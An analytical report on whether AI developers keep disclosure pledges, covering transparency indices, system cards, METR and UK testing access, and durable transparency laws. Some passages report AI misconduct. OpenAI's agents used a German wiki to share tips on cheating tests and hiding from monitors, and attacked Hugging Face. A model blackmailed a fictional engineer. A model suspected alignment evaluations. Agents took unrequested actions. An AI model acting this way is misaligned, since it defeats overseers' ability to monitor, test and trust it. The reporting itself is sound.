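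The two indices conflict less than they seem to. Among the eight companies that appear in both, the same three rank highest in each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which lead the transparency index, do not appear in the institute's index. So smaller rivals do share the least about safety, but only among companies trying to build the most capable models.

### Other measures that favour the leaders

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House about testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%.

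OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that large developers are more open, because some of the lower-scoring companies barely develop models, so parts of the commitments hardly apply to them, and Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

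Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could have kept any of the other seven and still received a zero from Wang and colleagues if it published no evidence. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 received a zero. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index had described their precautions, some because the researchers had asked, so at least some of the missing information was easy to disclose.

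The AI Agent Index uses information available at the end of 2025 and covers 30 AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing code. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the agents had their own system cards. OpenAI made two of the four, and Anthropic and Google made one each. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no third-party testing results for 23.

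The comparison is slightly unfair to other developers. Most agents outside China run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a company building on one may think the model's system card is enough. Leon Staufer, who led the work, disagrees, because an agent's tools, memory and planning can create risks that tests of the model alone would miss. The three market leaders are also far from thorough, with only four system cards across many products.

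OpenAI also does well at disclosing changes to models that are already in use. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on this and found that they earned an average of 44% of the available points. OpenAI came first with 62% and Meta last with about 22%.

### Did a market lead make the difference?

Comparisons between companies mostly count against the idea that a lead makes AI developers secretive. The leaders disclose more than the companies chasing them about safety tests, intended behaviour and updates, though much less than IBM or Writer about training data and computing. They may disclose more about safety simply because they have more staff to write documents, as large drug companies do for clinical trials.

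Changes within companies are more informative, but the record starts too late for OpenAI, the most important case. The first edition of the transparency index came out almost a year after ChatGPT, so there is no score for OpenAI from before it took the lead. OpenAI's score later fell from 49 to 35 while rivals were catching up. This could fit the theory that an incumbent is most guarded when it expects a challenge, but it is not evidence of what happened when OpenAI gained its lead.

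Anthropic is a better test because it grew from a minor developer into a leading one during the period studied. Its score rose from 36 in 2023 to 51 in 2024, then fell to 46 in 2025, when it wrote no report. Meta's score fell far more, in a year when it was struggling to keep up with the leading developers. If Meta had been gaining power, critics would probably have cited the drop as a clear example of a developer becoming secretive as it succeeded.

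The comparison between winners and similar companies that did not win gives no stable answer. Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count as the leaders. Between 2024 and 2025 their scores fell by an average of 8.3 points, while those of the other six companies fell by an average of 5.0:

(−8.3) − (−5.0) = −3.3

By this estimate, leading made a company slightly less open. But this depends on IBM, which rose 31 points. Without IBM, the others fell by an average of 12.2 points and the estimate becomes +3.9, which would mean that leading made a company more open. Because removing one company changes its sign, the estimate is too weak to support either conclusion.

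The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest more openness among leaders. On the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and a D 1, the average for the same three leaders did not change between the two editions, because Google DeepMind's improvement offset small declines at Anthropic and OpenAI. The average for the five other companies graded in both editions fell by about half a point.

The two editions are only half a year apart, though, and the panel changed slightly between them. Each panel member also decides how much weight to give each indicator. xAI's grade dropped from C to D in the first edition for which it did not return the institute's survey, so the missing survey may explain part of the decline.

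### Company priorities or shared incentives?

Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, and less on pressures that all companies share. Their main evidence is the wide range of scores. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score would be hard to explain if lawsuits and competition forced every developer into secrecy, as would Mistral's if customers or the public demanded openness from everyone.

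This is good evidence that companies have a choice, but other findings suggest that openness is harder for some companies than for others. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, so it may want to know about the training data before it buys. IBM advertises its models on this basis. A company's openness may therefore reflect what its customers want rather than its own priorities.

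The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. This explanation rests on shared incentives and covers most of the companies whose promises worry critics.

Developers probably also differ in how much disclosure would hurt them commercially. IBM said it spent about $10 million building its Granite 3 8B model, which is small by the standards of the leading developers. A rival would learn much less of commercial value from IBM's training methods than from OpenAI's. Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. This finding fits a wish to protect commercial secrets at least as well as it fits a lack of interest in openness.

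## Which AI disclosure pledges were dropped, narrowed or kept?

Most of the AI disclosure pledges that weakened did so while a rival was catching up or had just moved ahead, and some of the companies were behind at the time. A market lead is a strong candidate explanation in only two cases, OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4 and Anthropic's redactions in an outside assessment in November 2026. Even in those cases, the effect of a lead is hard to separate from that of rivalry, because a company guards its methods when they are valuable and it has rivals who could use them.

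### OpenAI's research and weights

OpenAI was a newcomer with no product when it made its first promise. In its founding statement, quoted by Fortune (2015), it said that "Researchers will be strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. Sharing patents is a promise, but "strongly encouraged" commits OpenAI to very little. An early mission statement described OpenAI as a nonprofit with 60 researchers and engineers that published at leading conferences and released open-source tools. OpenAI also said on its website that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that it expected to eventually keep some technologies private for safety reasons.

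OpenAI's leaders were less committed to openness in private. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup." OpenAI published the emails in March 2024, after Musk sued it.

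The emails suggest a mixture of insincerity and time inconsistency. Sutskever foresaw that openness would stop being useful, but the researchers it attracted had no way of knowing he expected this. OpenAI partly warned the public in its April 2018 charter, which said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing but did not give protecting a commercial advantage as a reason.

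| Model | Date | What OpenAI released | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | A paper at once, then the weights in four stages | Possible malicious use |
| GPT-3 | May and June 2020 | A detailed paper and paid access, without weights | Revenue, the difficulty of running the model, and misuse |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A report that left out the model's size, data and training method | Competition and safety |
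| gpt-oss | August 2025 | The weights of two models, without the training data | Wider access to AI |

Concern about misuse explains fairly well why OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI had nothing to sell, and it released the full model after nine months, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It would have had little reason to do that if it had been hiding a valuable asset. OpenAI probably overestimated the danger, since two researchers from Brown University had built and released a similar model by August 2019.

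The important change came with GPT-3, when OpenAI began keeping its best weights private for commercial reasons. It had set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft that July, but it still needed money, and the weights were what it had to sell. When it began selling access to GPT-3, it said openly that the income would pay for its research. This was two and a half years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI did not yet have a market to lead.

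GPT-4 is better evidence that a market lead weakens transparency. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous four months earlier, and the GPT-4 report withheld details of a kind that the GPT-3 paper had given. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was by then a more important reason for withholding them than safety, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. Withholding information for competitive reasons is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statement about private benefit. But Google was about to open its own chatbot to the public, so OpenAI had a serious rival as well as a lead.

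OpenAI returned to open weights after a shock from a competitor. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model with open weights. Within two weeks Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, adding that not all his colleagues agreed. In August OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. This resembles the behavior of the simulated firms that withdrew compatibility when they were far ahead and offered it again when a smaller rival caught up. However, OpenAI did not open its best models, and it disclosed little about the training data for gpt-oss.

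OpenAI has also started sharing some kinds of research more freely. In *Hello World*, the first post on a blog about alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), OpenAI said it would publish work that was early and narrow and would otherwise have stayed unpublished. Alignment notes are probably less commercially useful to a rival than a training recipe.

### Google's papers and Meta's models

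Google led AI research for years while publishing much of its work. In 2017, its researchers published the design of the transformer, which underlies almost all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. In its 2018 AI principles, Google pledged to "responsibly share AI knowledge", partly by publishing research.

Google became more guarded about publishing AI research after ChatGPT overtook it. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, told staff to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and made researchers persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the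 transformer papers under the new rules. Google DeepMind said the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Google can say that it kept its promise because the promise included the word "responsibly", but outsiders still get less information and get it later. Rivalry explains the timing much better than a market lead does, because Google was open while it was ahead and pulled back when it fell behind. It may have regretted publishing the transformer paper in particular and learned from that.

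In the July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to releasing its Llama models openly. He argued that Meta needed to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones, and that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He said Meta could afford to release them because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model."

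A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing the new safety risks of superintelligence. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release its weights. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

Meta did not lead the market when it became less open. Llama 4 had disappointed developers in 2025, and Meta had spent heavily on new staff and a new AI chief, Alexandr Wang. The change fits the earlier prediction that firms using AI to support another business have less reason to be open once the model itself becomes something to sell. The new hires may also have influenced the change. The stated reason in 2025 was danger, but this is a weaker explanation because Zuckerberg had considered safety in 2024 and concluded that it favoured openness.

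### Do leaders close while challengers open?

Two Chinese releases from late 2026 seem to support the idea that market leaders withhold their model weights while challengers publish them. In November Alibaba, a large online retail and cloud computing company, launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot, a much smaller company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights on 4 November. By early December the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent ranking, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

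Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September, while releasing smaller Qwen models openly, so it did not withdraw anything with Qwen4-Max. Developers who adopt the free models may later rent Alibaba's servers, so the company can gain from both open and closed releases.

Moonshot fits the pattern better. It began with a closed chatbot, lost attention to DeepSeek in early 2025 and released the weights of its Kimi K2 model that July. Its latest release also shows that a company worried about danger can sometimes stay open by changing what it releases. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution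 removed only a small part of the improvement.

Anthropic doesn't fit the theory well, because it never released the weights of its Claude models, even when it was a minor challenger. Mistral doesn't fit neatly either. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that open models which outsiders can examine are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe", yet it also sells closed models. What a company sells seems to matter at least as much as its market position. Challengers that need outsiders to adopt their models often open them, while companies that make their money by selling access to their best model keep it closed whatever their size.

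Leading AI companies may also want rules that affect other companies' openness. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a dispute over distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Advocates of open models warn that treating distillation as intellectual property theft could in practice restrict open-weight models, including some built independently. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness".

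### Late safety reports and very long ones

The most common disclosure promise among developers is to publish system cards. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta made it in their 2023 commitments to the White House, agreeing to publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations of significant new models. OpenAI later called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

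In February 2025 OpenAI released its deep research tool about three weeks before publishing the system card. Goldman and Kahn (2025) note in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing evaluations of powerful new models. This is an example of redefining which models a pledge covers. In May OpenAI put some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a public web page.

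Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when it was the strongest model on several rankings, and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish a model card until late August.

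xAI was a challenger and Google and OpenAI were leaders, and all of them shipped products before the paperwork was ready. That makes a race to release the likeliest cause. A wish to hide danger is possible, but the documents that did arrive late contained no obvious scandal that a delay would have helped to bury. OpenAI even wrote rivalry into its rules. Its revised safety framework of April 2025 says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements."

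Over the same period, some system cards grew much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long and described tests in which a model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 pages, although the company offered the model only to selected partners. Anthropic kept this promise while its market position improved, and included findings that drew negative press coverage.

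A 200-page report can still leave out the detail a reader would need to repeat its most important tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that researchers at AI companies read one another's system cards and risk reports to learn about practical problems, such as how to monitor a model, but often find too little detail to copy what a competitor did. Cotra also argues that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

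AI companies have kept publishing safety frameworks even where they have weakened the contents. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios. Those commitments concerned conduct rather than disclosure, and the reviewers could see the changes because the companies still published their frameworks.

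### Anthropic and the British tests

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to models for research and safety. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, grew out of that effort. The arrangement was voluntary, and Sunak's wording did not specify which models it covered or when access would begin.

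In September 2026 Anthropic left the UK's safety testing body out of its pre-release tests for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes British fears that only the US government would review advanced models. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined a second time by 25 September, and that OpenAI was also involved.

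The White House had asked both companies to let US officials check new models before British testers saw them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". The two companies had good reason to comply. In June, the US government had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 within weeks of its release, over a technique for getting around its cybersecurity safeguards. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, and also limited access to an OpenAI model. Another ban would have come at a very bad time because both companies were preparing to go public, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes.

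On 12 October the UK government said the institute would keep its early access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal. Asked whether it would last, Narayan said a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute received a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2. The institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

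Pressure from Washington explains this episode better than market lead, rivalry or lawsuits. It affected two competitors at once, and access returned when the governments settled the matter, although neither company had lost its market position. The cause of the first refusal is less certain, because news of the White House request came out about two weeks later. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment, since the institute's testers had caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for, but it resumed the tests within weeks.

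### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic has given steadily more access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside evaluator and Berkeley nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI. In the latest case, however, Anthropic let the public see less of the evidence.

| Date | What METR could examine | What the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot risk report, and further evidence on request | METR's review |
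| March 2026 | An unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's review, with criticisms |
| May 2026 | The research-automation part of Anthropic's February risk report | METR's finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| November 2026 | Extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | METR's conclusions, but less than half of the evidence it found most informative |

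METR described the first arrangement in its review of the pilot report and the second in METR (2026). The May finding in METR (2026) shows that the evaluator was willing to publish an unwelcome verdict and that Anthropic kept working with it afterwards.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees a workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is withheld because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

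METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it did both.

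METR also compared the public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic document. In the public version, from August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under double and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was probably true, but a reader would have assumed the speedup was further below double.

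METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

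The House of Commons business committee then asked for the missing evidence. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused on 4 December, calling the information highly commercially sensitive. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, and described the refusal as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

Anthropic did not break its October promise, which had reserved the right to redact, but it gave the public less than a reader of that announcement might have hoped for. Market lead may well explain this, because the more a company's methods speed up its research, the more a rival could gain by learning them. By comparison, in early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March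 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference, since evidence about runaway agents is embarrassing, but evidence about faster research is also commercially valuable.

Legal exposure may also have played a part. Anthropic was two weeks from going public when METR's assessment came out, and companies about to sell shares are careful about any statement they make on future progress. Anthropic did not mention this in its explanation.

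### Incidents and dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI promised to publish a framework for incident reports after it had failed to report an incident. Its AI agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so and said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events.

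That defence has some force, because reporting every odd thing a company's models do in testing would make the serious cases hard to find. It is less convincing for an event on somebody else's website. OpenAI had also declined to answer when two members of Congress asked whether there were other cases like its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The European Commission did receive an incident report about the wiki, which EU law may have required. Embarrassment and legal exposure explain the silence better than a market lead does, although OpenAI was launching its Astra model that month and would not have wanted the publicity.

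It is unclear whether OpenAI had published the framework by 5 December, almost three months after promising it "in the coming weeks".

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack but set limits on the review. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a few days in OpenAI's offices and could examine roughly one week of events. That left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after the week ended. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access and must weigh how hard to press.

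According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to the way communication with METR was handled, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

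Both accounts could be partly right. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator needs rules about who sends what, and employees can break such rules with good intentions. Without seeing the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied its rules as it would have in a less sensitive case. The three also wrote that they feared news of the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who are unsure what the rules allow may hold back even permitted comments, and an evaluator would then learn less from them.

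In May 2024, after Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, OpenAI dropped those terms and released former staff from them. The 2026 dismissals do not break that commitment, which concerned criticism by people who had left. Market lead explains little here. A wish to control sensitive information fits both accounts, which differ on whether that wish was legitimate.

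### How much does security excuse?

Security is the most respectable reason for withholding information, and sometimes it is clearly a good one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings and "are not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines" (Anthropic, 2026).

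An attacker could use the methods directly, so the danger alone could explain why the companies withheld them. The companies did promptly tell the US government, announce that the weaknesses exist, and say that the new post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to resist attack by quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems to that cryptography in the first half of 2027. Two direct competitors withheld the methods at the same time, which makes a commercial motive less likely.

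The secrecy about timing is harder to judge. Exact dates could help an adversary estimate how quickly its own models might find the same weaknesses, but would also show how promptly the companies acted. Outsiders have to trust the statement's assurance that there is no immediate threat.

The same defence is weaker for the METR redactions. Helping other developers move faster could be dangerous if, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has argued, the whole industry should slow down. But the information would also help Anthropic's competitors commercially, and the company's letter to Parliament relied on commercial sensitivity. When a redaction serves both safety and commercial interests, readers can't tell from the company's explanation which one motivated it.

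Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that secrecy about evidence itself harms safety. Companies cannot easily share details privately with competitors, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less than employees do from moving fast, cannot contribute to safety standards without evidence. And if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can judge the evaluator's competence or tell whether it was too friendly to the company.

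Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and METR itself did not publish its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation. Her argument is about which information evaluators should redact. Evidence that research has sped up is relevant to the risk everyone faces, while the techniques that sped it up are mainly useful to people building models. In practice the two overlap, and METR noted that it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

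One way to judge a security claim is to ask when the need for secrecy will end. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, watching for misuse before it released the full model. The need for secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses should fade as the world replaces the vulnerable systems, and the companies could then publish their methods. Anthropic has given no date or condition for restoring the evidence it removed from METR's assessment. It could set a condition without revealing anything, for instance by promising to release each item once its rivals had published the same technique.

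## Which commitment designs have lasted?

Promises of openness have lasted longest where the promiser could not cancel them alone and where a well-organised group would lose if disclosure stopped. Under those conditions, the information US companies must give investors has grown over most of a century, while some voluntary disclosures shrank or lapsed soon after a change of leader. No design has proved impossible to undo. Mexico's constitution protected its access-to-information regulator, but a majority large enough to amend the constitution abolished it.

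### Five features of a durable promise

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance so that the promiser either cannot break a promise or loses something by breaking it. Devices that protect openness differ in who can revoke the promise, who judges compliance, whether information is released automatically, what the promiser loses after a breach, and whether a powerful group benefits from the disclosure.

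Most of these features affect the condition for keeping a promise, p × L ≥ G, where p is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, L the loss if they do, and G the saving from the breach. Automatic release raises p, and so does an outside judge who rejects bad excuses. L can be tiny even when the written penalty is large. For example, US regulators never seem to collect the fines for unreported clinical trials. A promiser that can lawfully revoke its promise may avoid L altogether. Powerful beneficiaries matter over a longer period because they defend the rule whenever someone proposes to weaken it.

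| Design | Who can revoke it | Who judges compliance | Is release automatic? | What a breach costs | Who with power gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FOI law with independent appeals | The legislature | An outside body or court | No, somebody must ask | An order to release, sometimes a fine | Opposition parties, the press |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Congress, though an agency can narrow it | The agency and the courts | Yes, every year | Fines and lawsuits | Environmental groups |
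| Company reports under securities law | Congress, though an agency can narrow them | Auditors, the regulator and the courts | Yes, quarterly and yearly | Fines, lawsuits, sometimes prison | Large investors, stock exchanges |
| Federal Reserve transcripts | The committee itself | Nobody formally, but Congress watches | Yes, after five years | Trouble with Congress | Members of Congress |
| Irrevocable open-source licence | Nobody, for code already released | The courts | The code is already out | A failed legal claim | Rivals and large users |
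| Certificate Transparency | Browser makers | The browser's own check | Yes, before the certificate will work | Visitors see a warning instead of the site | Browser makers, large websites |
| Voluntary transparency report | The issuer | Nobody | No | Bad publicity | Often nobody |

### Why appeals matter

People who are refused a record usually can't tell whether the refusal was proper, but an independent appeals body can examine the case and overrule the agency. Honig, Lall and Parks, in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance*, tested how much such appeals matter in foreign aid, using data on 20,686 projects that 12 donor agencies financed in 183 countries between 1956 and 2016. Donor staff and independent evaluators had rated each project's success from 1 to 6.

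Honig and colleagues compared the change in project ratings after a donor adopted an access policy with the change over the same period at donors that had not adopted one. Access policies in general made almost no difference, raising ratings by an estimated 0.02 points. When the policy let people appeal to a body whose members did not report to the donor's staff, the estimate was 0.29 points, enough to lift a middling project to almost the 60th percentile. A written presumption in favour of disclosure, which many people regard as the mark of a strong policy, had no clear effect.

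Officials seem to have responded mainly to the possibility of an appeal. The World Bank handled only 71 appeals between 2010 and mid-2019, and just ten reached a final decision before the project ended. An activist from the Turkish city of Bartın asked about a disaster recovery project and lost two appeals because the Bank did not hold the information. The Bank's staff in Ankara still had to translate and scan large numbers of documents. One staff member told Honig and colleagues that everyone had been "frightened", and that staff became more careful about following the rules.

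Appeals may also encourage people to request information. After the Asian Development Bank created an appeals panel in 2011, the number of requests it received each year rose almost fortyfold, and the share it refused fell by more than 90 percentage points. The bank replaced its whole disclosure policy at the same time, so the panel may not have caused all of these changes.

The ratings measure whether aid projects succeeded, not whether promises lasted, and donors' own staff supplied many of them. Still, the results add to the concern about Mexico, where the internal auditors who now decide appeals in Congress would not count as independent under Honig and colleagues' test. Britain's FOI Act kept its outside commissioner and survived its 2015–16 review.

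### Pollution reports and the attempt to shrink them

A rule that requires regular publication makes information available without anyone having to request it. A well-known example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a gas leak killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. Companies that don't report face fines, and members of the public can sue them, although a 1998 Supreme Court ruling largely protects companies from these suits if they file their overdue reports before the case begins.

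The EPA initially saw the Toxics Release Inventory as burdensome paperwork, and manufacturers persuaded Congress to keep it narrow, according to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002). Companies could estimate their releases and change the method without telling anyone. But once the figures came out, journalists and local groups used them to rank the worst polluters, and large firms such as Monsanto promised deep cuts. Reported releases fell by nearly half in little more than a decade. This drop is limited evidence of better health, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

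The yearly figures became valuable to national environmental groups, so the groups had a reason to defend the inventory. The EPA expanded it under President Clinton. By 2002 the list of chemicals had more than doubled, and power plants and mines had to report too.

The George W. Bush administration tried to shrink the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's public record of toxic chemical waste. In December 2006 the EPA let more factories use a short form that names a chemical without giving the amount. It raised the limit for using this form from 500 pounds of waste a year to 5,000, provided that the factory released no more than 2,000 pounds of it into the environment. The EPA said this would save companies paperwork. It had also considered collecting the reports only every other year, but dropped that idea after protests. Twelve states sued over the new limit, and in March 2009 Congress restored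 the old one.

The EPA could narrow the inventory on its own authority but could not end it, because Congress had written the basic duty into law. Critics therefore only had to win back what the agency had removed. They were also lucky that Democrats had won the presidency and larger majorities in Congress four months before the repeal. The weaker rule might have lasted much longer if Democrats had lost.

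### Company accounts and union accounts

US securities law has lasted longer, and against richer opponents. Congress passed it in 1933 and 1934, after share prices on the New York Stock Exchange had fallen by 83%. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish regular financial reports, and the SEC enforces the rules. Fung and colleagues point out that such a law ought to have weakened, because its costs fall on a few powerful companies, which can easily organise against it, while its benefits are spread among millions of investors.

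The law was weak at first. It did not cover railway shares or shares that companies had already issued, and companies did not have to disclose their accounting methods until 1963. Most of the improvements followed scandals. In the 1960s conglomerates bought other companies and used creative accounting to inflate their profits. When their share prices collapsed, Congress required anyone bidding for more than 10% of a company's shares to disclose the bid, then lowered the threshold to 5%. After the energy company Enron failed in 2001, Congress set up new oversight of auditors and introduced prison terms of up to 20 years for executives who knowingly certified false accounts.

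A scandal can make stricter disclosure rules possible, but somebody has to push for them. Pension funds and other large investors wanted better information and had the staff and money to lobby for it. Stock exchanges feared that investors would leave. Some companies gained from stricter rules because they had good results to show or wanted a reputation for honesty. Coca-Cola and General Electric, for instance, chose to count share options given to staff as an expense, although this lowered their reported profits.

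Congress has loosened the rules as well. Since 2012, most companies with less than about $1 billion in yearly revenue have needed two years of audited accounts to go public, instead of three. The SEC also lets companies black out parts of their contracts. Despite these changes, the central duty to publish accounts remains.

A 1959 law on trade union finances had many of the same features but was far less successful. Congress passed it after hearings on corruption in unions. Unions had to file yearly accounts with the government, and officials could punish those that didn't. But a member who wanted to read the accounts had to visit a government reading room or order copies by post and pay by the page. In 1997 the Labor Department answered only 8,000 requests, although the law covered 13 million union members. About a quarter of unions were failing to file properly by 2000.

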